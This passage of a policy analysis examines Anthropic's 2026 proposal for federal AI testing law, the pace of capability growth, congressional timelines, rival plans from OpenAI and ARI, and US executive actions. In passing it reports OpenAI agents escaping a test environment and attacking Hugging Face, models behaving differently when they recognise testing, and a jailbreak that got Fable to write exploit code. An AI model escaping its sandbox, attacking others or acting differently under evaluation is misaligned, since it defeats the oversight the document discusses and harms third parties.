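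The acceleration may be OpenAI catching up. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests that the company had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied the accumulated research all at once. If so, the steep part of the curve will not last. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, mentions the philosopher Toby Ord's worry that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement, though Mowshowitz doubts it. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own curve on 4 December, and it also shows falling loss.

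The flat part of OpenAI's curve matters more for Amodei's argument. Mowshowitz points out that pretraining loss barely changed between GPT-4 in 2023 and GPT-5.2 almost three years later. Over that period, METR's estimate of the time horizon rose 60-fold, from about 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 to more than three and a half hours for GPT-5. OpenAI's gains must therefore have come mostly from later stages of training, in which models learn to reason through problems and use tools. The scaling law that Amodei cites accounts for little of the progress at one of the two leading companies during one of the fastest periods of improvement on record. His claim that AI improves quickly still holds, but the long record of the scaling laws is a weaker reason to be confident that it will keep doing so.

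### What happens while a bill is pending

If a bill takes 24 months and horizons double every d months, they grow by a factor of 2^(24/d) in that time. That factor is about 11 with the long-run doubling time of seven months, and about 100 with the 3.6 months METR reported in November.

| Delay | Growth if horizons double every 7 months | Growth if they double every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.3-fold | 1.8-fold |
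| 11 months | 3-fold | 8-fold |
| 24 months | 11-fold | about 100-fold |
| 48 months | about 115-fold | about 10,000-fold |

An 11-fold rise from 27 hours would give models that succeed at seven-week software projects half the time. A 100-fold rise would extend that to projects of more than a year. The figure in the bottom right-hand corner of the table would correspond to single tasks that take a person about 135 years, a length at which the trend is probably no longer meaningful.

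These figures illustrate how much can change during a delay, but they do not forecast danger. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that going from 3 to 30 minutes was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A horizon 100 times as long also does not make a model 100 times as dangerous, because harm depends on who can use the model, how well its safeguards work and how prepared its targets are. The UK AI Security Institute's February estimate for hacking tasks, a doubling every 4.7 months, is closer to the risks Amodei wants to regulate. It implies a 34-fold rise over 24 months, but it does not predict how many attacks will succeed either.

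At the older rate, if lawmakers cut a bill's passage from two years to three months, the law applies to models only slightly better than those they debated. At the newer rate, even a bill that passes in eleven months applies to models with horizons eight times as long.

### How long Congress takes

The average time a bill takes to become law is a poor measure of how fast Congress acts. A bill dies if it has not passed when the two-year Congress ends, so no successful bill can take much more than two years, however long its supporters have been trying. The 2023–2024 Congress enacted 274 laws out of more than 15,000 bills, and many of those laws did minor things such as naming post offices. The Senate passed the Kids Online Safety Act 91 to 3 in July 2024, more than two years after its sponsors first introduced it, but the bill died in the House that winter.

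Individual laws are more informative, as long as one remembers that they are the successes.

| Law | First introduced | Signed | In practical effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Aviation Act | May 1958 | August 1958 | December 1958 |
| Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) | September 2021 | March 2022 | No final reporting rule four years after signing |
| Law forcing the sale of TikTok | March 2024 | April 2024 | January 2026 |
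| TAKE IT DOWN Act | June 2024 | May 2025 | May 2026 for online platforms |

The Federal Aviation Act created the agency Amodei takes as his model for regulating AI. On 30 June 1956 two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon, in airspace where nobody was keeping aircraft apart, killing all 128 people on board. Congress first set up a temporary board to modernise air traffic control, and a presidential adviser recommended a single independent aviation agency in 1957. In the spring of 1958 military jets hit two more airliners. Senator Mike Monroney introduced the bill for the Act the day after the second crash, and President Eisenhower signed it 94 days later.

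Congress passed the Federal Aviation Act of 1958 three months after the bill was introduced, but almost 26 months after the Grand Canyon collision of 1956. The two-year wait was tolerable for air travel because airliners in 1958 were much like those of 1956. Congress also acted only after three collisions, which is discouraging for anyone who wants a law before the first disaster.

The TAKE IT DOWN Act is a better guide to how Congress now handles a popular, narrow technology bill. The law criminalizes publishing intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a request. The House passed it by 409 votes to 2. It still took eleven months to become law, because the first version expired when the previous Congress ended, and platforms then had another year to prepare. The total from introduction to full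 effect was 23 months, nearly the same as the 24 in the calculation above.

"Several years" is a fair estimate of how long a contested federal law takes, but a pessimistic one for a law that both parties want. States can be even faster. California's SB 53 passed 82 days after its sponsor turned it into a transparency bill.

### Passing a law and making it work

CIRCIA shows a different kind of delay, one that came after the law passed. After criminals shut down a major fuel pipeline in 2021, Congress took less than six months to pass a law requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cyberattacks within 72 hours. But the law left it to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to define which companies were "covered entities", and gave the agency three and a half years to finish the rule. In April 2024, CISA proposed a definition that would have covered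 about 316,000 organisations. Industry objected that this was far too many, and CISA postponed the final rule. In March 2026, four years after the law was signed, companies still could not be sure whether it covered them.

The TikTok law passed Congress in 50 days. It gave the app's Chinese owner until January 2025 to sell, and the Supreme Court upheld it. President Trump then repeatedly delayed enforcement, and the eventual deal closed a year after the deadline.

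In both cases the government acted promptly at first and then stalled. This complicates Amodei's view that legislation is mostly to blame for the delay. It also weakens the case for the usual remedy for slow legislatures, which is to pass a short statute and leave the details to an agency. An agency can't revise a rule quickly until it has written one, and a testing law for AI would depend on terms at least as hard to define as "covered entity". The aviation agency began work within months of the act that created it, partly because it took over the staff and duties of an existing agency.

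A long legislative process can at least give legislators time to respond to surprises. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and the draft had almost nothing on general-purpose models. Legislators added rules for them during the negotiations. A law passed sooner would have lacked those rules and been wrong for frontier models. The act took effect in August 2024, but the Commission could not fine developers of general-purpose models until August 2026, more than five years after the proposal.

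### "AI as Normal Technology"

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists then at Princeton University, dispute the importance of the speed gap. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* distinguishes between inventing a method, building products with it, and the spread of those products through society. They argue that invention can be very fast, but its effects arrive only as fast as people and organisations change. For example, factory owners gained little when they first replaced steam engines with electric motors. The large gains came decades later, after they had redesigned their buildings and retrained their workers. Adoption is slower still where mistakes are costly, as in medicine. On this view, a horizon that doubles every few months does not shorten the time governments have to act by nearly as much.

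Naam's internal figures fit this argument. So does *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), which tested six leading models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work and found that none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. For jobs and economic growth, Narayanan and Kapoor are probably right that society will have longer than Amodei's exponential suggests.

The argument that AI is adopted slowly is weaker for the four risks, because slow adoption delays protection more than it delays attacks. A criminal with a hacking model does not have to retrain a workforce or wait for a regulator. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during internal testing, before anyone had adopted the models. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that society should invest in resilience, meaning better defences around the model, and that defenders have AI too. But their own theory predicts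 that defences will spread slowly, because defenders are organisations and have to adopt new tools too. Project Glasswing supports this, since repairs fell far behind discoveries.

They also doubt that controlling access to models will work for long, and fear that it concentrates power in a few companies. That objection is about what a law should contain, so it applies even if Amodei is right about speed.

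### Is law always late?

Complaints that law lags behind technology are much older than AI. In 1922, the sociologist William Ogburn wrote of a "cultural lag" between material inventions and the customs and laws that adapt to them. In *The Laws of Disruption* (2009), the business writer Larry Downes argued, almost as Amodei does, that technology changes exponentially while social, economic and legal systems change incrementally. Legal scholars call this the pacing problem. In 2011, the legal scholar Gary Marchant divided it into two problems: many laws assume that technology stands still, and the legislatures, agencies and courts that should update them have been slowing down. CIRCIA is a good example of this slowdown.

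Other scholars think the lag is exaggerated. Lyria Bennett Moses argued in 2007 that most new technology raises no legal problem, because general rules already apply to it. New law is necessary only in some cases, such as when a technology makes possible a harm that no rule covers, or when it is unclear how an old rule applies. Rules written for one technology also go out of date fastest.

Her argument has some support from California, where SB 53 did not cover the Hugging Face attack but the attorney general sued OpenAI under older, general laws. Old laws can thus apply to new conduct without new legislation. But he sued four months after the attack, and this kind of lawsuit is possible only after someone notices an injury or a dangerous practice. For a risk on the scale of an epidemic, Amodei needs a rule that applies earlier, and no general law in the United States requires anyone to test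 a model before release.

### Haste and preparation

Many lawyers would also say that slowness is useful, and Amodei grants that it often is. The standard example of a law passed too quickly is the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in July 2002, about a month after the telecommunications company WorldCom admitted to an enormous accounting fraud. The legal scholar Roberta Romano argued in 2005 that the research available at the time gave little support to several of the act's main rules on corporate governance. The example is disputed, because other scholars have since defended the act and its costs to companies fell over time.

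The Federal Aviation Act passed almost as fast and has a much better reputation. One difference is that the government had spent the two years since the Grand Canyon collision studying the problem, and the bill followed year-old advice. This suggests preparing laws slowly and passing them quickly, which is close to what Amodei hopes to do with Anthropic's proposal.

Advocates had already spent years promoting the rules Romano criticised when the scandal gave them an opening. Having a proposal ready is therefore not enough. It also needs scrutiny before the emergency, and Anthropic should not be the main source of that scrutiny, because it would have to comply with the law it drafted. Romano later recommended that laws passed in a crisis should expire unless Congress renews them, much as Frazier recommended for AI.

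### Did the rest of 2026 bear out "a year or two"?

Amodei forecasts powerful AI between mid-2027 and mid-2028 if the trend holds. Six months of progress could not confirm that, but a stall would have been strong evidence against it. Progress did not stall, and the length of checkable tasks that models can complete kept doubling. OpenAI's models also solved famous open problems in mathematics, and Amodei's 2024 list of what powerful AI could do included proving unsolved theorems.

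There is also evidence that AI has begun to speed up its own development. METR examined Anthropic's internal data in October. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, capabilities were advancing about twice as fast (range 1.3 to 3 times) as between March 2024 and October 2025, and AI's own research work probably caused most of the increase. Outsiders cannot check this properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, as METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, now expects AI to automate AI research sooner than he had thought, but he still thinks a shortage of computing power for experiments could slow progress later.

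Forecasters have struggled to predict even single measures of AI progress. In January Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed that the longest time horizon at the end of 2026 would be 24 hours. In March she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that this already looked much too low, because Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours within weeks. METR's figure in November was 27 hours, so her first guess was close, at least for public models, although METR had switched to harder tasks by then.

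The forecast is open to doubt because powerful AI, as Amodei defines it, must also handle ordinary work like a good employee. In November the best models could not meet one small research group's standard for its staff or design an evaluation that METR wanted to use. At the current pace, models might overcome those failures within two years. But judgement is the ability with the least evidence of rapid improvement, so "a year or two" is a reasonable possibility, but the measurements do not support calling it "likely".

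Congress has a more certain timetable. Any bill that has not passed by 3 January 2027 expires with the current Congress and has to be reintroduced. If a new bill then takes 24 months, it will become law at the beginning of 2029, at least six months after the latest date in Amodei's forecast.

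## What was to replace transparency-only rules: mandatory testing and the power to block a release

On 10 June, alongside Amodei's essay, Anthropic published its Advanced AI Framework, a policy outline of about twenty pages that offered Congress a starting point. The framework places duties on the developers of the most capable models and gives a government agency ways to enforce them. Much of it repeats the transparency laws. The main additions are an outside evaluator and a power over releases, which the framework describes much less firmly than Amodei's essay does.

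### Whom the framework covers and what they owe

The rules proposed in Anthropic (2026) would cover a developer that meets two conditions. First, it builds models that take more than 10^25 operations to train, which is roughly the scale of GPT-4 in 2023 and a tenth of the threshold in SB 53. Second, it either earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The spending test would cover a well-funded new company that has no product yet, whereas SB 53 imposes most of its duties only on companies with large revenues.

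Covered developers would test their models for the four risks in Amodei's essay. They would publish a safety framework, name the executive responsible for it and certify each year that they had followed it. Each general release of a model with materially greater capabilities or materially weaker safeguards would need a system card. Every six months, developers would publish a report estimating the risk that remained after safeguards. It would cover every model they offer to customers and any substantially riskier model they use only internally.

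Developers would have to report critical safety incidents to the agency within 15 days. Unlike California's SB 53, Anthropic's definition would count the theft of a model's weights even if nobody was hurt. It otherwise closely follows SB 53, so OpenAI would probably not have had to report the July attack on Hugging Face under it either.

Within six months of the law's enactment, every covered developer would have to begin working with at least one outside evaluator that has no financial interest in the company. The evaluator would read the unredacted risk report, use the developer's most capable models and question its staff. It would publish its own view of the risks and of whether the redactions were justified. The developer could protect trade secrets but could not otherwise stop the evaluator from publishing criticism.

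The rest of the framework concerns defences that help wherever an attack comes from, so they would offer some protection against foreign models that no American agency can block. Anthropic wants sellers of synthetic DNA to screen their orders and customers, and governments to stockpile reusable respirators for essential workers. It also wants the national cybersecurity agency to handle 10 to 100 times as many reported software flaws, each in under seven days. Project Glasswing's backlog of unrepaired flaws is a good argument for this increase. In *AI #173*, Zvi Mowshowitz called the developers' duties "not ambitious" and the defensive measures insufficient, though he supported both.

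### One model, from test to blocked release

Suppose a developer with $2 billion a year in AI revenue trains a model that can guide a novice through making a pathogen, and adds filters to block such requests. In March it offers the model to a few hundred business customers, and it plans a public release for September. Under Anthropic's framework, events could then run as follows:

1. In June the developer publishes its risk report. It describes the danger and concludes that the filters reduce the remaining risk to a low level.
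2. In July the outside evaluator publishes its review. Its staff got past the filters easily, and it concludes that the model as deployed poses a significant risk of catastrophic harm.
3. In August the agency treats this conclusion as a violation. Depending on which option Congress has chosen, it either issues an order itself or asks a court for one.
4. The order restricts access to the model and forbids the developer to deploy further covered models until it has corrected the problem. The September release does not go ahead.

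The agency could also act on three procedural violations: the developer failed to complete or publish a required report or evaluation, the evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest, or the evaluator had too little time or access to do the work properly.

The order comes in time only because the developer released the model in stages. If it had offered the model to everyone in March, it would have had to publish a system card first. But Anthropic would not require the evaluator to finish, or even start, before a release, so the public would have had the model for four months by the time the critical review appeared. The agency could then seek a fine or hold up the developer's next model, but Anthropic would let it restrict a model already on the market only "in extreme cases".

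Those four months also matter commercially. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI whom Willison (2026) quotes, points out that developers recover a significant part of a frontier model's training cost in the few months after release. A developer could therefore earn much of a model's revenue before an outsider had reported on the model.

The violation in this example also concerns models "as deployed", so it is unclear whether an agency could use it against a finished but unreleased model that it expected to be dangerous. Congress could fix this with one sentence requiring an outside evaluation before each major release. Amodei's comparison with airplanes suggests that he wants such a requirement, but Anthropic's framework does not include it.

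### "Blocked or reversed"

In the essay, Amodei writes that the release of models that fail to meet high safety standards "should be blocked or reversed". A few lines later, his list of proposals changes this to a power to "block or deter" deployment, the phrase Anthropic also uses in the framework. A fine can deter a release, but a company with enough money can pay it and release the model anyway.

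The framework leaves Congress to choose how strong the power should be. The strongest version would let the agency order a company to stop deploying new models and to restrict the ones already in use, while the weakest would only let it sue for a fine. Anthropic says legislators can mix these elements and could begin with a "lighter-touch model". Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Amodei wanted a federal agency able to block a release immediately, "from Day 1". This account fits the essay better than the framework. The draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress in the autumn relied on the courts.

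Anthropic lists several ways to prevent arbitrary or political use of the power:

- The agency would act only on the four specified violations, never on its own assessment of a model's risk.
- It would have to go to court for any remedy. In an emergency it might act provisionally, but the order would lapse if a court did not uphold it within a set period.
- It would hold models of equal capability to the same standard and could not favour or punish a developer for unrelated reasons.
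- Developers could challenge its decisions through a fast judicial review.

Allowing the government to block a release only for specified violations is the strongest protection against an official with a grudge, but it leaves the most important decision, whether a model poses significant risk, to the evaluator rather than the government. If a lenient evaluator found no such risk, an agency with contrary evidence could only argue that the evaluator was unqualified, had a conflict of interest, or lacked time or access. Anthropic recognises that companies may seek out the most lenient evaluators. It suggests that the government rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random in high-stakes cases, but it does not make this a condition.

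A developer's own finding of significant risk would also count as a violation. A company that searched hard for dangers and reported them frankly would therefore risk penalties that a less thorough competitor would avoid. SB 53 similarly discourages developers from making strict promises.

Anthropic sets stricter terms for preemption, the overriding of state laws by federal law, than for enforcement. It says Congress should override state law only if it enacts a regime that meets or exceeds "the strongest measures" in the framework. Even then, federal law should displace only state rules on the specific functions it has taken over, such as testing for catastrophic risk, and courts should resolve any ambiguity in the states' favour. Compliance would not give a developer immunity from lawsuits. If Congress chose the framework's lighter options, it would therefore not meet Anthropic's condition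 for overriding California's law. This is a real concession, because Anthropic would find one national rule easier to follow than several state ones.

### How far the aviation comparison holds

Amodei's model for the agency is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which checks an airliner at several points. A type certificate approves the design, and a production certificate approves the manufacturer's system for building it. Each finished aircraft then needs an airworthiness certificate. Before that, the manufacturer can fly prototypes only under an experimental certificate, which restricts where they fly and who is on board. Anthropic's framework has no equivalent of the experimental certificate. Developers would report on the risks of their internal models, but they would not need approval for a test environment like the one OpenAI's agents escaped from.

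The FAA judges designs against published standards, many of them numerical. An airliner's structure must hold for at least three seconds under 1.5 times the greatest load expected in service. Passengers and crew must be able to evacuate a full cabin in 90 seconds with half the exits blocked. Engineers aim to keep the probability of any failure that would destroy the aircraft to about one in a billion per flight hour.

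AI has no standards comparable to aviation's load factors, which rest on decades of flight data and accident investigations. The closest is Anthropic's threshold of 1.8 critical errors in its virus-protocol trial. An agency could adopt that threshold now, but nobody knows how many deaths a model that failed it would cause. Unlike aircraft, AI models sometimes recognise that they are being tested and behave differently. Most of the danger from AI-assisted weapons also comes from people who will deliberately search for whatever the tests missed.

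When a design has features the FAA's rules did not foresee, the agency writes "special conditions", extra requirements for that design which the manufacturer must meet before certification. An AI agency would probably spend most of its early years doing similar work. It would need staff who could recognise which new abilities mattered, and Anthropic's limit on the agency's own judgement would leave that work largely to the evaluators.

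Aviation also shows the risk of delegation. The FAA lets manufacturers' employees make many of its technical findings, and Boeing's staff did much of this work on the 737 MAX. FAA officials did not fully understand the flight-control software that helped cause two crashes in 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people. Congress strengthened the FAA's supervision of delegated work in 2020. Anthropic's framework is stricter than the FAA's on this point, because evaluators could have no financial stake in the developer. But an aircraft manufacturer must show that its design complies before it can sell any aircraft, while a developer under Anthropic's framework could release a model unless somebody had established a violation.

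After the second crash, the FAA grounded every 737 MAX in the United States for 20 months. A developer that runs a model on its own computers could withdraw it just as completely, probably within hours, but nobody can recall a model once thousands of people have downloaded its weights.

Speed is the other large difference. Certifying a new type of aircraft can take five to nine years, while AI companies release several models a year. In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell concluded that approval regulation, in which a government licenses a product only after it has passed a minimum of testing, would suit frontier AI poorly if applied simplistically. An AI agency would have to finish its reviews in weeks while still working out what to measure. The FAA analogy supports Amodei's view that a dangerous product should face inspection before sale, but it gives much less support to the idea that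 a government could set up such inspections quickly.

### OpenAI's evaluator and ARI's regulator

OpenAI had published its own federal plan eight days before Anthropic. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) would require the most capable models to be evaluated before public release. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests frontier models, would do the evaluations, and the requirement would begin once it had enough expertise and capacity. CAISI would recommend safeguards but could not approve or block a release. The developer would publish the findings and its response to them. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty.

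OpenAI wants the government to test models before release but would not give the tester the power to block them. Anthropic's proposal includes that power but does not require the test to come before release. A law that combined OpenAI's timing with Anthropic's strongest remedies would be closer to Amodei's essay than either company's plan.

In August, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) published a third design in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*. Amodei thanks ARI's president, Brad Carson, for comments on drafts of his essay, but the group was unimpressed by the developers' plans. It complained that no law or proposal at the time required a developer's safety practices to be adequate for the risks. That is slightly unfair to Anthropic, whose framework would impose penalties if a model posed a significant risk despite its safeguards. But Anthropic would let each developer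 write its own safety framework, and no official would set a minimum standard for it.

ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* gives that job to the government. A regulator would set minimum standards for every developer's safety framework and revise them regularly. Government examiners would check whether the developer followed its framework and whether the framework was good enough. Some would form a standing team for the developers, like the Federal Reserve's team for the largest banks. Private evaluators could take part only after the government had certified that enough competent ones existed, and the government would always conduct some examinations itself.

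ARI would also let senior officials named in the statute immediately halt a model's training, internal use or release. The order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it, and the court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. This power would have applied to the Hugging Face attack, when the models were still in testing, but it is not clear that either company's plan would have. To use it, the government would first have had to know about the attack, which is one reason ARI wants examiners in regular contact with developers.

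| | Anthropic | OpenAI | ARI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Over 10^25 operations, and $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending a year | "Most capable" models, with no figure | At least 10^26 operations and $100 million a year on training |
| Who writes the safety standard | The developer | The developer, with advice from CAISI | The government |
| Who tests | The developer and an outside evaluator | CAISI, plus outside auditors | Government examiners, perhaps joined later by private ones |
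| Can the government stop a release? | Yes, in the stronger options | No | Yes |
| State laws on the same risks | Congress overrides them only with an equally strong regime | Congress overrides them | States can go further than federal law |

ARI's plan is the only one of the three that fully meets the definition of binding regulation, but it has weaknesses. The regulator could never lower the level of safety it had once required. This would stop companies from backsliding, but a cautious official might also keep a useless test for fear of appearing to weaken protection, and Amodei's complaint about wasted compliance effort would apply. ARI also adds "harmful manipulation", including foreign influence operations, to the list of risks. Officials can more easily abuse the power to judge what counts as manipulation than the power to judge a virus protocol. As a general safeguard that neither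 company includes, the whole regime would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it.

### Missing tests and missing testers

All three plans depend on people who can measure the risks. Khan (2026) examined OpenAI's blueprint provision by provision in a commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology that borrows the blueprint's title, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. She found that the blueprint's most important requirements depend on test methods, definitions and qualified assessors that do not yet exist. She left Anthropic's framework for a later paper, but much of her criticism also applies to it.

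The lack of measurements affects Anthropic just as much. Khan notes that there is no accepted way to measure loss of control or recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better ones. These correspond closely to two of the four risks in Anthropic's framework, and Anthropic ran into this problem when it assessed Claude Mythos Preview's research ability. Testing is further along for cyberattacks, where the UK's AI Security Institute has built simulated networks that other evaluators could copy.

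Khan also criticises OpenAI for never defining "severe risk". Anthropic is clearer about the size of the harm, because it recommends California's definition of catastrophic risk, but it does not define the "significant" risk that would trigger a penalty. One evaluator might apply the word to a one-in-a-hundred chance of catastrophe and another to a one-in-a-million chance. Since the agency could not substitute its own judgement, which models stayed on the market would depend on how "significant" was interpreted.

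Anthropic concedes that "a mature independent evaluation ecosystem does not yet exist" but still wants every covered developer to engage an independent evaluator within six months of enactment. This is more realistic than it sounds, because the evaluator would have to write an informed opinion rather than certify a model against a standard, and METR had done similar work on Anthropic's own data by October. Anthropic's redactions to METR's report show why evaluators would need a legal right to discuss what they saw.

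Khan suggests a simpler solution, in which government staff test the models directly. Governments usually rely on private assessors when there are too many products for officials to inspect, but there are only about five frontier developers. Government staff might also be able to start sooner, and would be easier to keep independent. Anthropic calls government testing ideal but leaves it for later, while ARI would start with it. The UK institute shows that a government can do this work, though the incident during its July test of Mythos 5 shows that it can go wrong. Khan expects the main shortage to be skilled staff, because AI companies pay far more than governments, while running the tests is comparatively cheap.

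Anthropic's plan avoids one of the faults Khan found in OpenAI's. If CAISI were overloaded, OpenAI's deadline rule would let developers release models untested. Khan would prefer a short extension. Anthropic's plan treats a missing evaluation as a violation, so the developer must find an evaluator in time.

Khan worries most that Congress could override state laws before the federal tests and agency are ready. Overriding the laws can take a day, but building the tests and the agency takes years, and in the meantime neither state nor federal rules would work. Anthropic's conditions for preemption reduce this risk but don't remove it, because they require Congress only to enact a strong regime. ARI's language on preemption is nearly the same, but it would keep full state authority until Congress "enacts and implements" one. The four-year wait for the federal rule on reporting cyberattacks suggests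 that requiring implementation is worthwhile.

### Would the rules protect Anthropic from competition?

David Sacks, an investor and President Trump's former AI adviser, has repeatedly accused Amodei of seeking "regulatory capture". In August he dismissed the proposed agency as "a DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences. He predicted "long queues as AI models wait for testing and approval" and an advantage for China, which would not adopt the same limits (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*). The Washington Examiner opinion article *Anthropic Armageddon* also argued that more regulation would probably entrench Anthropic and undermine its competitors.

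Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, describe regulatory capture as industry co-opting regulation to put private welfare ahead of public welfare. A company can do this by securing rules that keep rivals out or rules too weak to constrain it. Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) found that "regulation stifles innovation" was among the claims people most often used to justify capture by AI companies. Sacks's objection is a version of that claim. That doesn't make it false, but opponents of regulation may also be acting in their own interest.

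Amodei replied on X that Anthropic tries "very hard" to write proposals that slow frontier companies while helping smaller competitors. Many of the rules it has supported exempt companies below a certain revenue or training cost. The framework supports his claim, since it would impose no duties on a startup below the thresholds and all of them on Anthropic. Ball's point about the few profitable months after release also suggests that delays would hurt the leading companies most.

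The charge is more plausible for companies close to the threshold. Khan, writing about OpenAI's plan, compares the audits and evaluations to a tollbooth that a startup reaches just as it enters the frontier. If compliance costs $20 million a year, that would be 4 percent of revenue for a company earning $500 million, but about 0.03 percent for Anthropic, whose revenue was running at $65 billion a year in August, according to Kahn. Axios similarly points out that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts that certification would require.

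Companies that publish their model weights could have the most difficulty with these rules, because they can't restrict access to a model that people have already downloaded. Anthropic doesn't publish the weights of its main models, so it would gain if competitors stopped publishing theirs. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reported in July that Google and OpenAI had joined dozens of signatories to a letter on open-weight models, while Anthropic had not. Amodei denied ever having called for a ban and described less capable open models as "a public good". He says he wants rules that allow open models but address their particular risks. The framework does not explain how its power to restrict a deployed model would work for open models.

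Kahn thinks the fear of regulatory capture is exaggerated. He notes that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants, although they face far more rules than AI companies do at the federal level. But a restaurant costs very little compared with a frontier model, and there are very few frontier developers even without federal rules. Fortune (2026) reported that Amodei has conceded that AI tends to concentrate power, but he attributes this to the cost of computing power, not to regulation. If he is right, finding only a few frontier companies in five years would not by itself show that a testing law had kept others out.

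Better evidence would come from companies near the threshold. Sacks would have a good case if they waited longer for evaluations than the largest developers, or deliberately kept their training runs and budgets just below the limits. Amodei's case would be stronger if new companies kept crossing the threshold and reached the market about as fast as the leaders. Khan also warns that whoever defines the benchmark for self-improvement defines what counts as dangerous. A regulator short of its own experts might adopt the tests that Anthropic and OpenAI already use, and those companies would then have shaped the law even if every startup were exempt from it.

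No such data can exist until a law is in force, so for now the best evidence is the framework itself. Its thresholds and its protection of state laws run against Anthropic's commercial interest. But it also lets developers write their own safety standards, allows fines as the only penalty, and does not require an evaluation before release, all of which ease the burden on Anthropic. As the framework is written, capture is more likely to take the form of rules too weak to constrain Anthropic than rules that shut out small competitors.

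## What government did: executive action and bills, May to December 2026

Amodei's complaint about slow government fits Congress much better than the US executive branch. The executive branch had begun to act on frontier models before he published his essay, and two days after it appeared, the Commerce Department used a power much like the one he was asking for. Congress had bills in preparation, but none had become law by early December.

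### Voluntary testing

On 5 May 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let the government evaluate their models before and after public release, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026). Developers may supply versions with safeguards reduced or removed so that testers can see what the underlying model can do. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reported that CAISI had renegotiated its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. Five large developers had agreed to government testing, although no federal law required it.

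President Trump planned to sign an executive order on frontier models at a ceremony with technology executives on 21 May. He cancelled the event because he disliked the text, telling reporters he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China, according to PBS. The draft had given the government 90 days to review a new model. The version he signed privately on 2 June allowed 30 days, as the law firm Taft notes in *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*.

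The White House order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, says the government may have access to a model for up to 30 days before the developer releases it to "other trusted partners", who get it early so that they can strengthen their own security. Taft and others instead describe the review as taking place before the model's public release. If the public gets the model later than those partners, the government could have it for more than 30 days before the public does.

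Trump gave agencies until 1 August to design the scheme. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would use classified tests to decide which models were good enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". Companies could choose whether to take part, and Trump specified that this part of the order did not authorise compulsory licensing or preclearance. He also gave agencies 30 days to set up a clearinghouse to coordinate finding and fixing software flaws, a task that had overwhelmed volunteers during Project Glasswing.

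The order came eight weeks after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which is quick for any government. But the scheme tests only for cyberattack risk, one of the four risks in Amodei's essay, and companies can decline to join.

### The order of 12 June

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It gave Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to a small number of Glasswing partners. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June the company received a government letter ordering it to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. The order took effect immediately. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

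A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Commerce did not publish it or explain its legal basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) concluded that the department had most likely relied on a 2018 export control statute. The statute lets Commerce privately tell a company that it needs a licence for an activity that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. Commerce has regularly sent such letters to companies that sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China. US export law also treats transferring controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, which would explain how the order could apply to Anthropic's staff.

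Just Security called the order's breadth unprecedented because it covered every foreign national and models that had not previously been under export restrictions. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had stretched laws about transferring technology to cover merely using it. People who use Fable over the internet receive its answers but not its weights, so a court might have doubted that Anthropic was exporting anything.

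The letter also gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published the same day, said the company understood that the government had learned of a jailbreak, a way to bypass a model's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the information came from a report by Amazon researchers, who had prompted Fable into identifying several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, writing code that showed how to exploit the flaw.

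Anthropic obeyed but disputed the reasoning. It argued that nobody can yet make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks, so recalling a model over every narrow jailbreak would halt new releases across the industry. It later reported that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the exploit, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small, older models. If so, the jailbreak gave attackers only what was already available.

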